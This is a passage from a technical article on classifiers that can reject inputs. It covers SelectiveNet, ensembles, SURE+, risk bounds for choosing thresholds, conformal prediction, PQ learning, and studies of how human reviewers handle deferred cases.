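Here h² is the feature vector with every entry squared, and every weight in w is positive. Squares eventually outgrow any linear function. For example, if a network had one feature h, a "cat" logit of 5h and an extra logit of 0.1h², the "cat" logit would be higher at h = 5 (25 against 2.5). The two would be equal at h = 50, and the extra logit would be higher at h = 100 (1,000 against 500).

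Rashid and colleagues prove that, under a weak condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, a ReLU network will choose the extra class for almost every input once that input is scaled up far enough. Hein and colleagues had called this kind of guarantee an open problem for neural networks. The guarantee doesn't cover nearby novel inputs such as dogs, because a dog's features may be no larger than a cat's. For those inputs, PreLoad depends on the outliers used in training, like any other extra class.

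### Learning to reject at a target coverage

Geifman and El-Yaniv's SelectiveNet trains a network to label inputs and to reject them at the same time, without using outliers. The network has a shared body and three output heads. The prediction head f gives the label, the selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary head h also learns to predict the label from every training image. After training, the network gives a label for an input x only if g(x) is above 0.5, and the auxiliary head is ignored.

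The developer chooses a target coverage c before training. The loss is

L = α · [R(f, g) + λ · max(0, c − φ(g))²] + (1 − α) · L_h

R is the selective risk, computed with cross-entropy instead of the count of wrong labels, and φ is the coverage, the average of g. L_h is the auxiliary head's ordinary loss on all the images, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Without the coverage penalty, the network could get a low selective risk by accepting only a few easy images. If the target is 0.8 and the coverage is 0.7, the penalty is 0.1² · λ, or 0.01λ. There is no penalty above the target.

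According to *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a network without the auxiliary head concentrates on the share c of the training images before it has learned good basic features, and overfits to them. The auxiliary loss prevents this by making the shared body learn from every image.

This design lets the prediction head specialize in the inputs the system will accept. Geifman and El-Yaniv reported that it had consistently lower risk than an ordinary network with a confidence threshold at the same coverage. But the target coverage is part of the loss, so a developer who later wants a different coverage has to retrain the network or move the threshold away from 0.5.

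The selection head learns only from pictures of known classes and uses the same features as the prediction head. Like a second model built on those features, it can learn that murky pictures of trucks are risky to classify, but it can't learn this about pictures of dogs, which are not one of the known classes.

### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. A Bayesian neural network replaces a single set of parameters with a probability distribution over many sets that fit the training data, and averages their predictions. Both methods can reveal uncertainty that one network can't, by showing where different solutions to the same task disagree.

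The standard measure of uncertainty is the entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability. For any ensemble,

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The disagreement term is called epistemic uncertainty, and the members' own entropy is called aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose two networks choose between cat and truck:

| Picture | Probabilities of "cat" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
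|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murky picture | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Static | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Dog | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Each network is confident about the static, but they favor different labels, so their average is not confident. The error can therefore be detected from the ensemble's confidence but not from either network's alone. On the dog, both networks make the same mistake, so the ensemble is as confident as its members.

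Such agreement is likely when the members share their training data. None of them was trained to separate dogs from cats, and all of them learned that fur and ears indicate "cat" rather than "truck". Different random starting points can produce different features, so some members may respond differently to a dog, but the training does not encourage them to do so.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue more generally that disagreement between plausible sets of parameters can't be a measure of novelty. As a network sees more familiar data, fewer sets of parameters remain plausible, and with unlimited data the disagreement disappears, even though novel inputs are still novel. The researchers illustrated this with features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and a Bayesian final layer that chose between airplane, dog and truck. As they added training data, the range of plausible final layers narrowed,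 and detection of novel inputs got worse until it was close to that of a single ordinary layer.

This is weaker evidence against ensembles than against the Bayesian layer in the experiment. The researchers did not test an ensemble, and they kept the features fixed, whereas each member of an ensemble learns its own. The argument also concerns unlimited data, so disagreement between members could still be useful with realistic amounts. In Rabanser's results, averaging five networks brought the ranking of labels closer to perfect, but those results concerned mistakes on known classes. For new classes, a developer can repeat the test of leaving out a known class and check whether the members disagree on it.

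Rashid and colleagues point out that Bayesian networks don't guarantee the best possible confidence far from the training data either. They add that a more elaborate version designed to fix this addresses novel inputs near that data only as a secondary concern.

### SURE+

Li, Sha and colleagues took a different approach in SURE+ (2026), a combination of general training techniques that needs no collection of outliers. It builds on an earlier recipe called SURE, and its loss adds up three cross-entropies:

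L = L_CE + L_RegMixup + L_RegPixMix

The first is the ordinary loss. RegMixup blends two training images and their labels, so a blend of 60% cat and 40% truck has a target of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for truck. RegPixMix mixes an image with texture pictures or altered copies of itself and keeps the original label.

SURE+ also looks for a flat minimum, a set of parameters around which the loss stays low. At each step, the method moves the parameters a short distance ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and minimizes a weighted sum of the losses at both points:

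γ · L(θ) + (1 − γ) · L(θ + ε)

Finally, it keeps a running average of the parameters over the course of training and uses that average as the finished network:

θ_avg ← τ · θ_avg + (1 − τ) · θ

The averaged parameters change the signals inside the network, so one more pass over the training data recomputes the statistics for batch normalization.

The table shows how the results of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 changed as the researchers put the recipe together. The score is plain confidence (MSP). The measure is DS-AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve for mixed familiar and novel images, multiplied by 1,000. Lower values are better.

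| Training | Accuracy | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 202.4 | 367.6 |
| RegMixup, flat minimum, older form of averaging | 80.7% | 187.3 | 352.5 |
| Running average instead | 80.6% | 185.3 | 420.1 |
| Recomputed statistics added | 80.5% | 183.6 | 355.6 |
| Newer flat-minimum method | 80.8% | 181.9 | 368.0 |
| RegPixMix added (SURE+) | 81.7% | 173.5 | 314.0 |

Some of the improvement comes from fewer mistakes on known classes. On familiar images alone, AURC fell from 61.6 to 39.4. At the original accuracy, a perfect ranking would give 27.9 and a random one 226.8, so the ordinary network was 17% of the way from perfect to random. At the new accuracy, a perfect ranking would give 18.0 and a random one 183.4, so a ranking 17% of the way between them would give 46.0. By this rough calculation, better accuracy without better ranking would lower AURC on these images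 by about 16.

Mistakes on familiar images make up a smaller share of accepted inputs once the test includes novel images, because the system then accepts more inputs. On this estimate, accuracy directly explains at most 16 of the 29 points gained on near OOD inputs and at most 16 of the 54 gained on far OOD inputs. The rest must come from ranking labels better or accepting fewer novel images.

The table gives little sign that the features that improve accuracy also make far OOD images easier to recognize as novel. Before the researchers added RegPixMix, accuracy had risen by 3.5 points, but the far OOD result was no better than with ordinary training. RegPixMix then raised accuracy by less than a point and produced all of the far OOD gain. The original PixMix alone gave 374.2, so the benefit seems to depend on the combination.

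Novelty detection still improved only modestly, with the AUROC for separating familiar images from novel ones rising from 0.808 to 0.821 on near OOD inputs and from 0.793 to 0.830 on far ones. Adding the nearest-neighbor distance as a second score further improved the far result for SURE+, from 314.0 to 252.9 (lower is better), but left the near result at 173.5.

### Larger models and more data

A developer can also start from a network pretrained on a much larger collection of images. Li, Lu and colleagues compared 12 networks, from a ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data using DINOv2, a method that needs no labels. They set a threshold on the maximum logit so that 95% of ImageNet images passed. A ResNet-50 then accepted 80% of the novel images in ImageNet-OOD, while ViT-G/14 accepted 45%.

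This is a large improvement, though 45% is still too many for most uses. The linear "oracle" trained on novel examples also beat the best of six ordinary detectors at every size tested.

Li, Sha and colleagues later fine-tuned the ViT-L/16 network from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, on ImageNet, once with ordinary training and once with SURE+. The DeiT-B row comes from their comparison of post-hoc scores. All the results use MSP alone.

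| Network and training | Accuracy | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B, trained on ImageNet | 81.8% | 241.4 | 98.1 |
| DINOv3, ordinary fine-tuning | 86.9% | 168.3 | 48.1 |
| DINOv3, SURE+ | 88.5% | 156.0 | 38.1 |

Switching to the larger pre-trained network reduced the near OOD figure by 73 points, and SURE+ reduced it by another 12. The networks differ in size, design and training data, so we can't tell from the table which difference mattered most. Like the models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, DINOv3 was probably trained on many of the supposedly novel categories.

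SURE+ has almost no advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on near OOD inputs when both use a good second score. With ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values before scoring, SURE+ reached 144.7 and ordinary fine-tuning 146.4 (lower is better). Fine-tuning with PixMix alone did better than either, at 139.8, when paired with the Mahalanobis distance. On far OOD inputs, SURE+ with ReAct had a clearer advantage, at 31.6 compared with 39.3 for ordinary fine-tuning with ReAct.

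## Setting the threshold and what it guarantees

A reliability score only ranks predictions, so the developer must also choose the lowest score at which the system still gives a label. If the developer knows how much worse a wrong label is than no label, Chow's rule determines this threshold. Otherwise, developers usually start from the highest selective risk that users can tolerate, such as 1%. To show that the system meets this limit, they need an upper bound on the true error rate, because the rate on held-out examples may be lower by chance.

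### An upper bound on the error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, find a threshold in four steps:

1. Choose a tolerable selective risk r* and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail.
2. Run the classifier on m labeled examples that it didn't train on, and sort them by reliability score.
3. For a candidate threshold, count the n accepted examples and the k errors among them, and calculate an upper bound b on the selective risk.
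4. Use the threshold with the highest coverage whose bound is no more than r*.

The bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors among n examples would have a probability of only δ:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from n. With no errors, only one term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For 300 accepted examples and δ = 0.05, b is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.0099. A developer who fixed the threshold in advance and found no errors in 300 accepted examples can be 95% confident that the selective risk is below about 1%.

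A few errors raise the bound considerably:

| Errors | Bound if 300 examples are accepted | Accepted examples needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The 95% applies to the procedure, not to any single label. If many developers each drew a fresh held-out sample, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true risk.

The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but a poor score reduces coverage. For example, if a classifier has an error rate of 5% and its scores are random, its selective risk is 5% at every threshold, so the procedure will almost never find a threshold that meets a 1% limit.

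### Trying several thresholds

If a developer tries ten thresholds and keeps the best one, its result may be due to luck. If each threshold's bound has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%. The simplest correction is to divide δ, here 5%, by the number of thresholds.

Geifman and El-Yaniv keep this number small with a binary search. They start in the middle of the sorted list, then move to a lower threshold if the bound meets the limit and to a higher one if it doesn't, halving the remaining range each time. This takes about log₂ m steps for m examples, or about ten steps for 1,000 examples. The table shows the effect of the correction when the overall δ is 0.05.

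| Thresholds tried | δ for each | Bound for no errors in 300 | Error-free examples needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 0.05 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 10, by binary search | 0.005 | 1.75% | 528 |
| All 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.2% | 986 |

Another option is to fix a list of thresholds before looking at the labels, test them from strictest to most lenient, stop at the first one whose bound exceeds the limit, and keep the last one that passed. This needs no correction for testing several thresholds, because the developer can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The strictest threshold must accept at least 299 examples, or it can't meet a 1% limit at 95% confidence.

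Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the binary search on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network and plain confidence as the score. They used about 5,000 images to choose each threshold and another 5,000 to test it, with δ = 0.001.

| Target risk | Reported bound | Risk on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.98% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
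| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The reported bounds seem too low for that δ. At the 1% target, the threshold accepted about 3,910 of the images used to choose it, with about 31 errors. For those counts, the formula gives a bound of 1.3% without a correction and 1.5% after dividing δ by 13, the number of steps in the search. The reported bound of 0.99% holds with only about 88% confidence, not 99.9%. The risk on the test images stayed below all six targets, but a single split can't confirm a 99.9% guarantee. A developer should calculate the bound from the counts instead of expecting the same coverage from 5,000 examples.

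Some developers have a target for coverage instead of risk, for instance because human reviewers can handle only a quarter of the inputs. The threshold must still come from held-out data. In their SelectiveNet experiments, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a confidence threshold that accepted 75% of the CIFAR-10 training images but only 64% of the test images. Networks tend to be more confident on images they trained on, so a threshold set on those images is too strict. SelectiveNet overshot the same target, with a coverage of 80%.

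Coverage doesn't depend on whether the labels are right, so the developer can correct it with unlabeled examples. The threshold becomes the score that 75% of the n held-out inputs exceed. With probability 1 − δ, the true coverage is then within

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the target. For δ = 0.05, this is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.9 points with 5,000.

### New classes in the traffic

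The bound on selective risk assumes that the inputs the classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. Even a few inputs from new classes violate this assumption, and the bound is then no longer guaranteed to hold.

Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of familiar inputs, and 1% of the accepted labels are wrong, the maximum allowed. The system then receives 10,000 inputs. Of these, 2% belong to new classes, and 40% of the inputs from new classes pass the threshold.

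| Inputs | Received | Accepted | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,800 | 7,840 | 78.4 |
| New classes | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 7,920 | 158.4 |

The error rate among accepted labels is 158.4/7,920, or 2.0%, twice the bound. Inputs from new classes make up only 1% of the accepted inputs but account for half of the errors.

Better performance on familiar inputs alone can't restore this guarantee. Even if the system made no mistakes on the 7,840 familiar inputs it accepts, the 80 novel inputs it accepts would give a risk of 80/7,920, slightly above 1%. The developer has to reduce the number of novel inputs that pass. If a better score or a stricter threshold halved the error rate on accepted familiar inputs to 0.5%, and the system still accepted 80% of familiar inputs, the total risk would stay within 1% only if at most about 20% of the novel inputs passed.

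The developer could also draw the held-out examples from real traffic and count every label given to an input from a new class as an error. The bound would then cover new classes too, because the statistical argument works for any mixture of inputs, but it would hold only while the mixture stayed the same. People would also have to check each accepted label in the sample, including labels on inputs from classes nobody expected.

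### Thresholds chosen on the wrong novel data

Developers without a sample of real traffic often use some other collection as a stand-in for the novel inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong stand-in on a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-100. They chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 photographs as the novel data, then tested those thresholds with MNIST digits as the novel data. They used plain confidence to judge whether the label was right and ReAct to judge novelty. The table gives F1 in percent.

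| Score | Thresholds chosen with CIFAR-10 | Thresholds chosen on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Li, Sha and colleagues present the result as evidence that the advantage of two scores carries over to new data. But with the transferred thresholds, the pair beat ReAct alone by only 1.1 points. It lost 5.9 points from having its thresholds chosen on the wrong novel data, more than either single score lost, perhaps because it had two thresholds to get wrong.

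All the transferred thresholds were too strict for the digits, so the system rejected some correct labels. For the pair, the threshold on confidence was 0.927 when chosen with CIFAR-10 and 0.371 when chosen on the test set. With another pair of collections, the thresholds could just as easily be too lenient, which would be worse for users. This was one test with one network, so the size of the loss may not be typical. Li, Sha and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds chosen on held-out data may fail under distribution shift, and they suggest choosing them on artificial data from generative models.

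### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one label or none, and it guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

A common version measures how badly a label fits an image as one minus the label's softmax probability. The developer calculates this misfit for the correct label of each of n held-out examples and sorts the values from smallest to largest. For a 90% guarantee, the cutoff is the value at position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up. With 999 examples, that is the 900th value. For a new image, the system returns every class whose misfit is at most the cutoff.

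Suppose the cutoff is 0.70, so the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.30. The clear cat has a confidence of 0.965, so its set is {cat}. The murky truck has probabilities of 0.615 for "cat" and 0.373 for "truck", so its set is {cat, truck}. That set includes the correct label even though the predicted label, "cat", is wrong.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the 999 held-out ones, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. This guarantee holds for any network, however inaccurate its probabilities are.

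A developer might turn these sets into a reject option by giving a label only when the set contains exactly one class. But the 90% is an average over all inputs, and the error rate among single-label sets can be higher than 10%. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images get a single label and the other 500 get all three. A set with all three labels always contains the correct one, so all the errors are among the single-label sets. If 100 sets are wrong, the error rate among the labels given is 20%. A developer who wants to limit selective risk should use the bound described earlier.

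A set of known classes can't contain a new one, so for a dog, even the set {airplane, cat, truck} is wrong. If 2% of the traffic is novel, a 90% guarantee falls only to 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%, even though every set for a novel input is wrong. The set may also give no warning that the input is novel. If the classifier assigns a dog a confidence of 0.97 for "cat", the output is {cat}, the same as for a clear photograph of a cat.

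The developer can use the same symmetry argument to set the threshold for a novelty score. If the developer sets aside 999 familiar images and rejects any new image that ranks among the 50 most unusual of the combined 1,000, the system rejects at most 5% of familiar images on average. This limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about the share of dogs that the system rejects, because the calculation didn't include any dogs.

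### Reweighting for covariate shift

When the inputs change but their correct labels don't, a developer can repair conformal sets by giving more weight to held-out examples that resemble the inputs in use. The weight is a ratio of densities:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_held-out(x)

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 held-out photographs were taken by day and 100 at night, but half of the photographs in use were taken at night. Each daytime example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each nighttime example a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The cutoff then comes from the weighted ranking. Because 100 photographs now account for half the total weight, the reweighted sample is only as informative as about 360 equally weighted examples, by a standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw².

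Reweighting assumes that the chance of each label for a given input stays the same, that the weights are accurate, and that every kind of input that occurs in use also occurs in the held-out data. If the 1,000 included no night photographs, no weighting could make up for their absence. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues note in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that the last assumption is common in work that guarantees a low error rate under covariate shift. They cite Ben-David and Urner's 2012 result that learning under such a shift is intractable in the worst case without assumptions of this kind.

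New classes violate these assumptions. If dogs look unlike anything in the held-out data, the density in the denominator is zero, so there is no valid weight. If dogs have the same features as cats, the weights exist, but the probability that an input with those features is a cat has changed.

### Limits on learning from familiar data

Franc and colleagues proved that no method trained only on familiar data can guarantee a nearly optimal rejection rule for every kind of novel input, so better calculations can't make these methods work for every new class.

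In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extension of their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues ask when a learner can succeed using only familiar examples. They require one algorithm to work for every problem in a given collection. As the amount of familiar data grows, the gap between the algorithm's average loss and the lowest its family of classifiers allows must shrink to zero, at a rate that holds for the whole collection.

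If the collection includes every possible pair of familiar and novel distributions, no algorithm meets the standard except in trivial cases. The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either familiar or novel. If the classifier can't distinguish dogs from cats, the best rule depends on how common dogs are, which the familiar data don't show.

Even in collections where familiar and novel inputs never coincide, Fang and colleagues find that fully connected neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Roughly, this is because any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and a gap may contain novel inputs or familiar ones that the learner hasn't seen. The results are similar when the measure is the AUROC instead of average loss, so the problem isn't just choosing a threshold.

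The number of possible digital images is finite, but too large for that to help much. A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 values between 0 and 255, which allows about 10^7,398 different images. For a single known class, the theorem also requires the learner to choose from a family that contains almost every possible rule for accepting and rejecting inputs.

Fang and colleagues obtain more useful results for narrower collections. With a finite number of familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of those distributions, a single rule is nearly the best possible both on familiar inputs and on every kind of novel input in the collection. Digits among photographs can satisfy this condition, but dogs that look exactly like cats can't, because the best rule for cats accepts the same images that the best rule for dogs rejects. The researchers conclude that developers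 should design different detection algorithms for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

Some of the pessimism depends on requiring one rate for the whole collection. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish this uniform standard from a non-uniform one, under which the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. They show that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker standard, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. This weaker guarantee is less useful to a developer, because it can establish that enough data will eventually work without giving one sample size that is enough for every case.

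### PQ learning

A learner can avoid some of these limits if it also receives unlabeled inputs from the system's actual use. Goldwasser and colleagues developed this idea as PQ learning, where P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q the distribution of the inputs in use. Q can differ from P in any way, and an adversary may even choose it. The learner gets n labeled examples from P and n unlabeled ones from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set of inputs to accept, and with high probability these satisfy

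Pr(x is rejected, for x from P) + Pr(x is accepted and h(x) is wrong, for x from Q) ≤ ε

The system therefore makes few mistakes in use and rejects few inputs of the kind it trained on. No method can guarantee a low rejection rate on Q, because rejecting everything may be the right policy if Q has nothing in common with P. But the rejection rate in use can exceed the rate on training inputs by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the distance is 0.3 and the system rejects 2% of inputs from P, it rejects at most 32% from Q.

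Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rival classifiers:

1. Train a classifier h on the labeled examples.
2. Search the same family of classifiers for a rival that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted inputs from Q as possible.
3. Reject every input on which h and the rival disagree.
4. Repeat until no rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the inputs from Q.

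Suppose each input is a number, and the correct label is "yes" if the number falls within some unknown interval. The training examples between 3 and 6 are all "yes", and the rest, below 1 and above 8, are all "no". Rival classifiers that fit these examples can disagree only between 1 and 3 and between 6 and 8. If many inputs after deployment fall in these gaps, Rejectron rejects them and can label the others safely.

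The proof works because the true labeling rule is a possible rival. This rule agrees with h on all the training examples, because h makes no errors there. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted inputs from Q, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, so the search couldn't have stopped. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the inputs from Q, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, which is why it seldom rejects new inputs from P.

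### The price of the guarantee

PQ learning needs much more data than ordinary learning. Let d be the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which measures its complexity as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary learning needs about d/ε examples when P and Q are the same, while PQ learning needs about d/ε². With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 examples versus 100,000. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some problems require the larger number with any algorithm.

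The constants raise the price further. Their theorem bounds the rejection rate on P by ε* and the error rate on Q by 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples of each kind, ε* is 3.4%, so the error rate could be as high as 6.8%. Large neural networks have a far higher VC dimension, so the bound is too loose to be useful for them. Training a neural network also isn't guaranteed to find the best rival.

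The error rate in the guarantee is a share of all inputs from Q, not just the accepted ones. If the system accepts 5% of all inputs and mislabels 2% of all inputs, 40% of the labels it gives are wrong. A developer who needs to limit selective risk therefore also has to account for the acceptance rate.

The theory also assumes that some classifier in the family is always right. If even the best one is wrong on 1% of inputs in both training and use, no learner can guarantee that the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P will both be below 3.5%.

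Finally, the correct labels must follow the same rule in training and in use. A dog has no correct label in a classifier that chooses among airplane, cat and truck, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It can apply to a classifier that only decides whether a picture shows a cat, since the correct answer for a dog is "no". Goldwasser and colleagues give the similar example of a system that separates normal lung scans from abnormal ones and then receives scans from patients with COVID-19. But the guarantee fails for the cat classifier if its features are identical for dogs and cats.

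### Using a whole batch of inputs

A batch of unlabeled inputs can reveal a problem that no score could find one image at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lowercase handwritten letters and tested them on two mixtures. In the first, half the images were capitals of the same letters. In the second, an adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of it. A score fixed in advance rates all the copies nearly the same, so a confident mistake on one is repeated on thousands. But the copies form a dense cluster in the unlabeled data, and a method that examines the whole batch can detect it.

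The researchers tested a simplified version of their method, which trained a model to distinguish the training images from the unlabeled ones and rejected images that were clearly from the unlabeled group. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate on both mixtures and rejected few of the ordinary lowercase letters. SelectiveNet, which doesn't use unlabeled inputs, had an error rate of 0.81% on the capitals but 77% on the copied mistakes. The test is artificial, but the same weakness could matter if many users happened to send similar images that the classifier gets wrong.

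This approach suits systems that can process inputs in batches. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that other systems could apply it in retrospect, for example by checking a day's scans for an unusual group. They advise against it where the training data underrepresent some people, as with face classifiers trained mainly on light-skinned faces. The system might withhold labels from one group of people more often than from others, so collecting more diverse training data is better.

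*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning from single labels to sequences of actions. The learner imitates an expert, such as a driver, and may stop when it can't act reliably. It receives the expert's actions in the training environment, but in the new environment it receives only unlabeled recordings of the situations the expert went through, such as dashcam videos without the steering commands.

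If Rejectron were applied separately at every step, errors could add up over the sequence, so the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the sequence's length. The SeqRejectron algorithm instead chooses a small set of "validators", which are alternative policies that also fit the training data, and stops as soon as one of them disagrees with the main policy. A few validators are enough because of another symmetry argument. If the expert's policy and K validators all came from the same random draw, the chance that the expert would disagree with the main policy before any validator did is at most 1/(K + 1), or 1% with 99 validators.

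The expert's policy isn't a random draw, so Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to show that a single way of choosing the validators works for every policy that could be the expert's. When the policies are deterministic and the total loss from mistakes has a fixed limit, the number of recordings needed no longer depends on the length of the sequence, though it still grows as 1/ε², as in PQ learning. For policies that choose actions at random, they prove that the number of labeled recordings needed must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, even for a single step.

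## Running a classifier that can reject

When a system withholds a label, someone or something else has to deal with the input. The developer also has to keep checking the labels it does give, because the inputs may change after deployment.

### Where rejected inputs go

The most obvious option is to send rejected inputs to a human reviewer. At 80% coverage, a system that receives 10,000 inputs a day sends 2,000 to review. If each takes 30 seconds, that is almost 17 hours of work a day.

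The load also rises when the inputs become less familiar. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 daily inputs start to come from new classes, and the system rejects 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Reviewers then receive 600 + 1,800 = 2,400 inputs a day, and a team that can handle 2,000 falls another 400 behind each day. Lowering the threshold would shrink the queue, but the system would then accept more doubtful labels while more of its inputs come from new classes.

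A second sensor or model can resolve some of the inputs the classifier rejects. Another photograph from a better angle may settle whether a murky picture shows a cat or a truck. A larger model trained on the same classes may also settle it, but that model has no correct label for a dog either, so it needs its own rejection threshold.

The remaining option is a safe default, an action that does little harm whatever the input is. A photo library can leave a picture untagged, and a vehicle can slow down. Hospitals have fewer safe defaults, since leaving a patient untreated can be as harmful as giving the wrong treatment.

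Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, estimated the review load for motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten pictures contain no animal. A group of models filters out the empty ones and defers a picture to a person when its score falls in an uncertain middle range. If that range were set to defer 1% of pictures, people would review about 1,000 of 109,000 pictures a month. The researchers estimated that this would take at most three hours, compared with 302 hours for reviewing everything.

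The saving is smaller if we use the researchers' own timings. The 302-hour total is based on ten seconds per picture, but they say an easy picture takes only one second. With easy pictures counted at one second each, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours.

### Showing or hiding the label

Researchers often estimate how well a person and a classifier will work together by combining decisions that each made separately. This assumes that people judge a rejected input just as they would have without the classifier.

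Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption in an online experiment with 198 participants, who looked at deferred camera pictures and said whether an animal was present. Each participant saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's label, and 20 with both. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the notice alone. The researchers think the notice may have made people concentrate harder.

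Showing only the label reduced accuracy on average. A correct label raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points compared with no message, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. Half the labels in the experiment were wrong by design, so the net loss was 1.8 points. The model was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred, so the loss in practice would be nearer 0.7 points.

Bondi and colleagues don't expect these results to hold for every dataset or for experts. Two specialists who took the same survey also did better with the notice, but the label affected them differently.

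Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that withholding a prediction can change which errors people make. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. A model gave a separate prediction for each condition. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other group, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions and a few right ones.

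The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction. It shows missed treatments as a share of the treatments patients needed, and unneeded treatments given as a share of the treatments they didn't need.

| What the clinicians saw | Treatment accuracy | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
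| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

(Each column comes from a separate statistical model, so the figures in a row don't fit together exactly.)

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments. For every 100 needed treatments, clinicians missed 11 more than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though all of them had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The conditions whose predictions were still shown may also have come to mind more easily.

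The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to both changes. The system also used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. A real reliability score would let some wrong predictions through, and clinicians would then see the kind of prediction that did the most damage.

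The clinicians came from hospitals in nine US states, but all 45 cases came from one medical center. The clinicians made treatment decisions in an online survey based on past records rather than in a live deployment. Among those who had used a decision support tool before, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among the others. The difference might reflect experience with such tools, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

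The two experiments' results may reflect how easily people could misread a deferral. Each camera picture involved only one question, so a deferral notice could only mean that the picture was hard. The clinicians saw a withheld prediction next to displayed ones, so they could misread it in more ways. A developer should therefore test the exact message with the people who will review the inputs, and count missed cases separately from false alarms.

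### When reviewers make mistakes

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every rejection, but a rejection is worth more when the reviewer is likely to be right. Methods for "learning to defer" take this into account. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, explain, the best policy for minimizing errors is to defer an input x when

P(the reviewer is right | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x)

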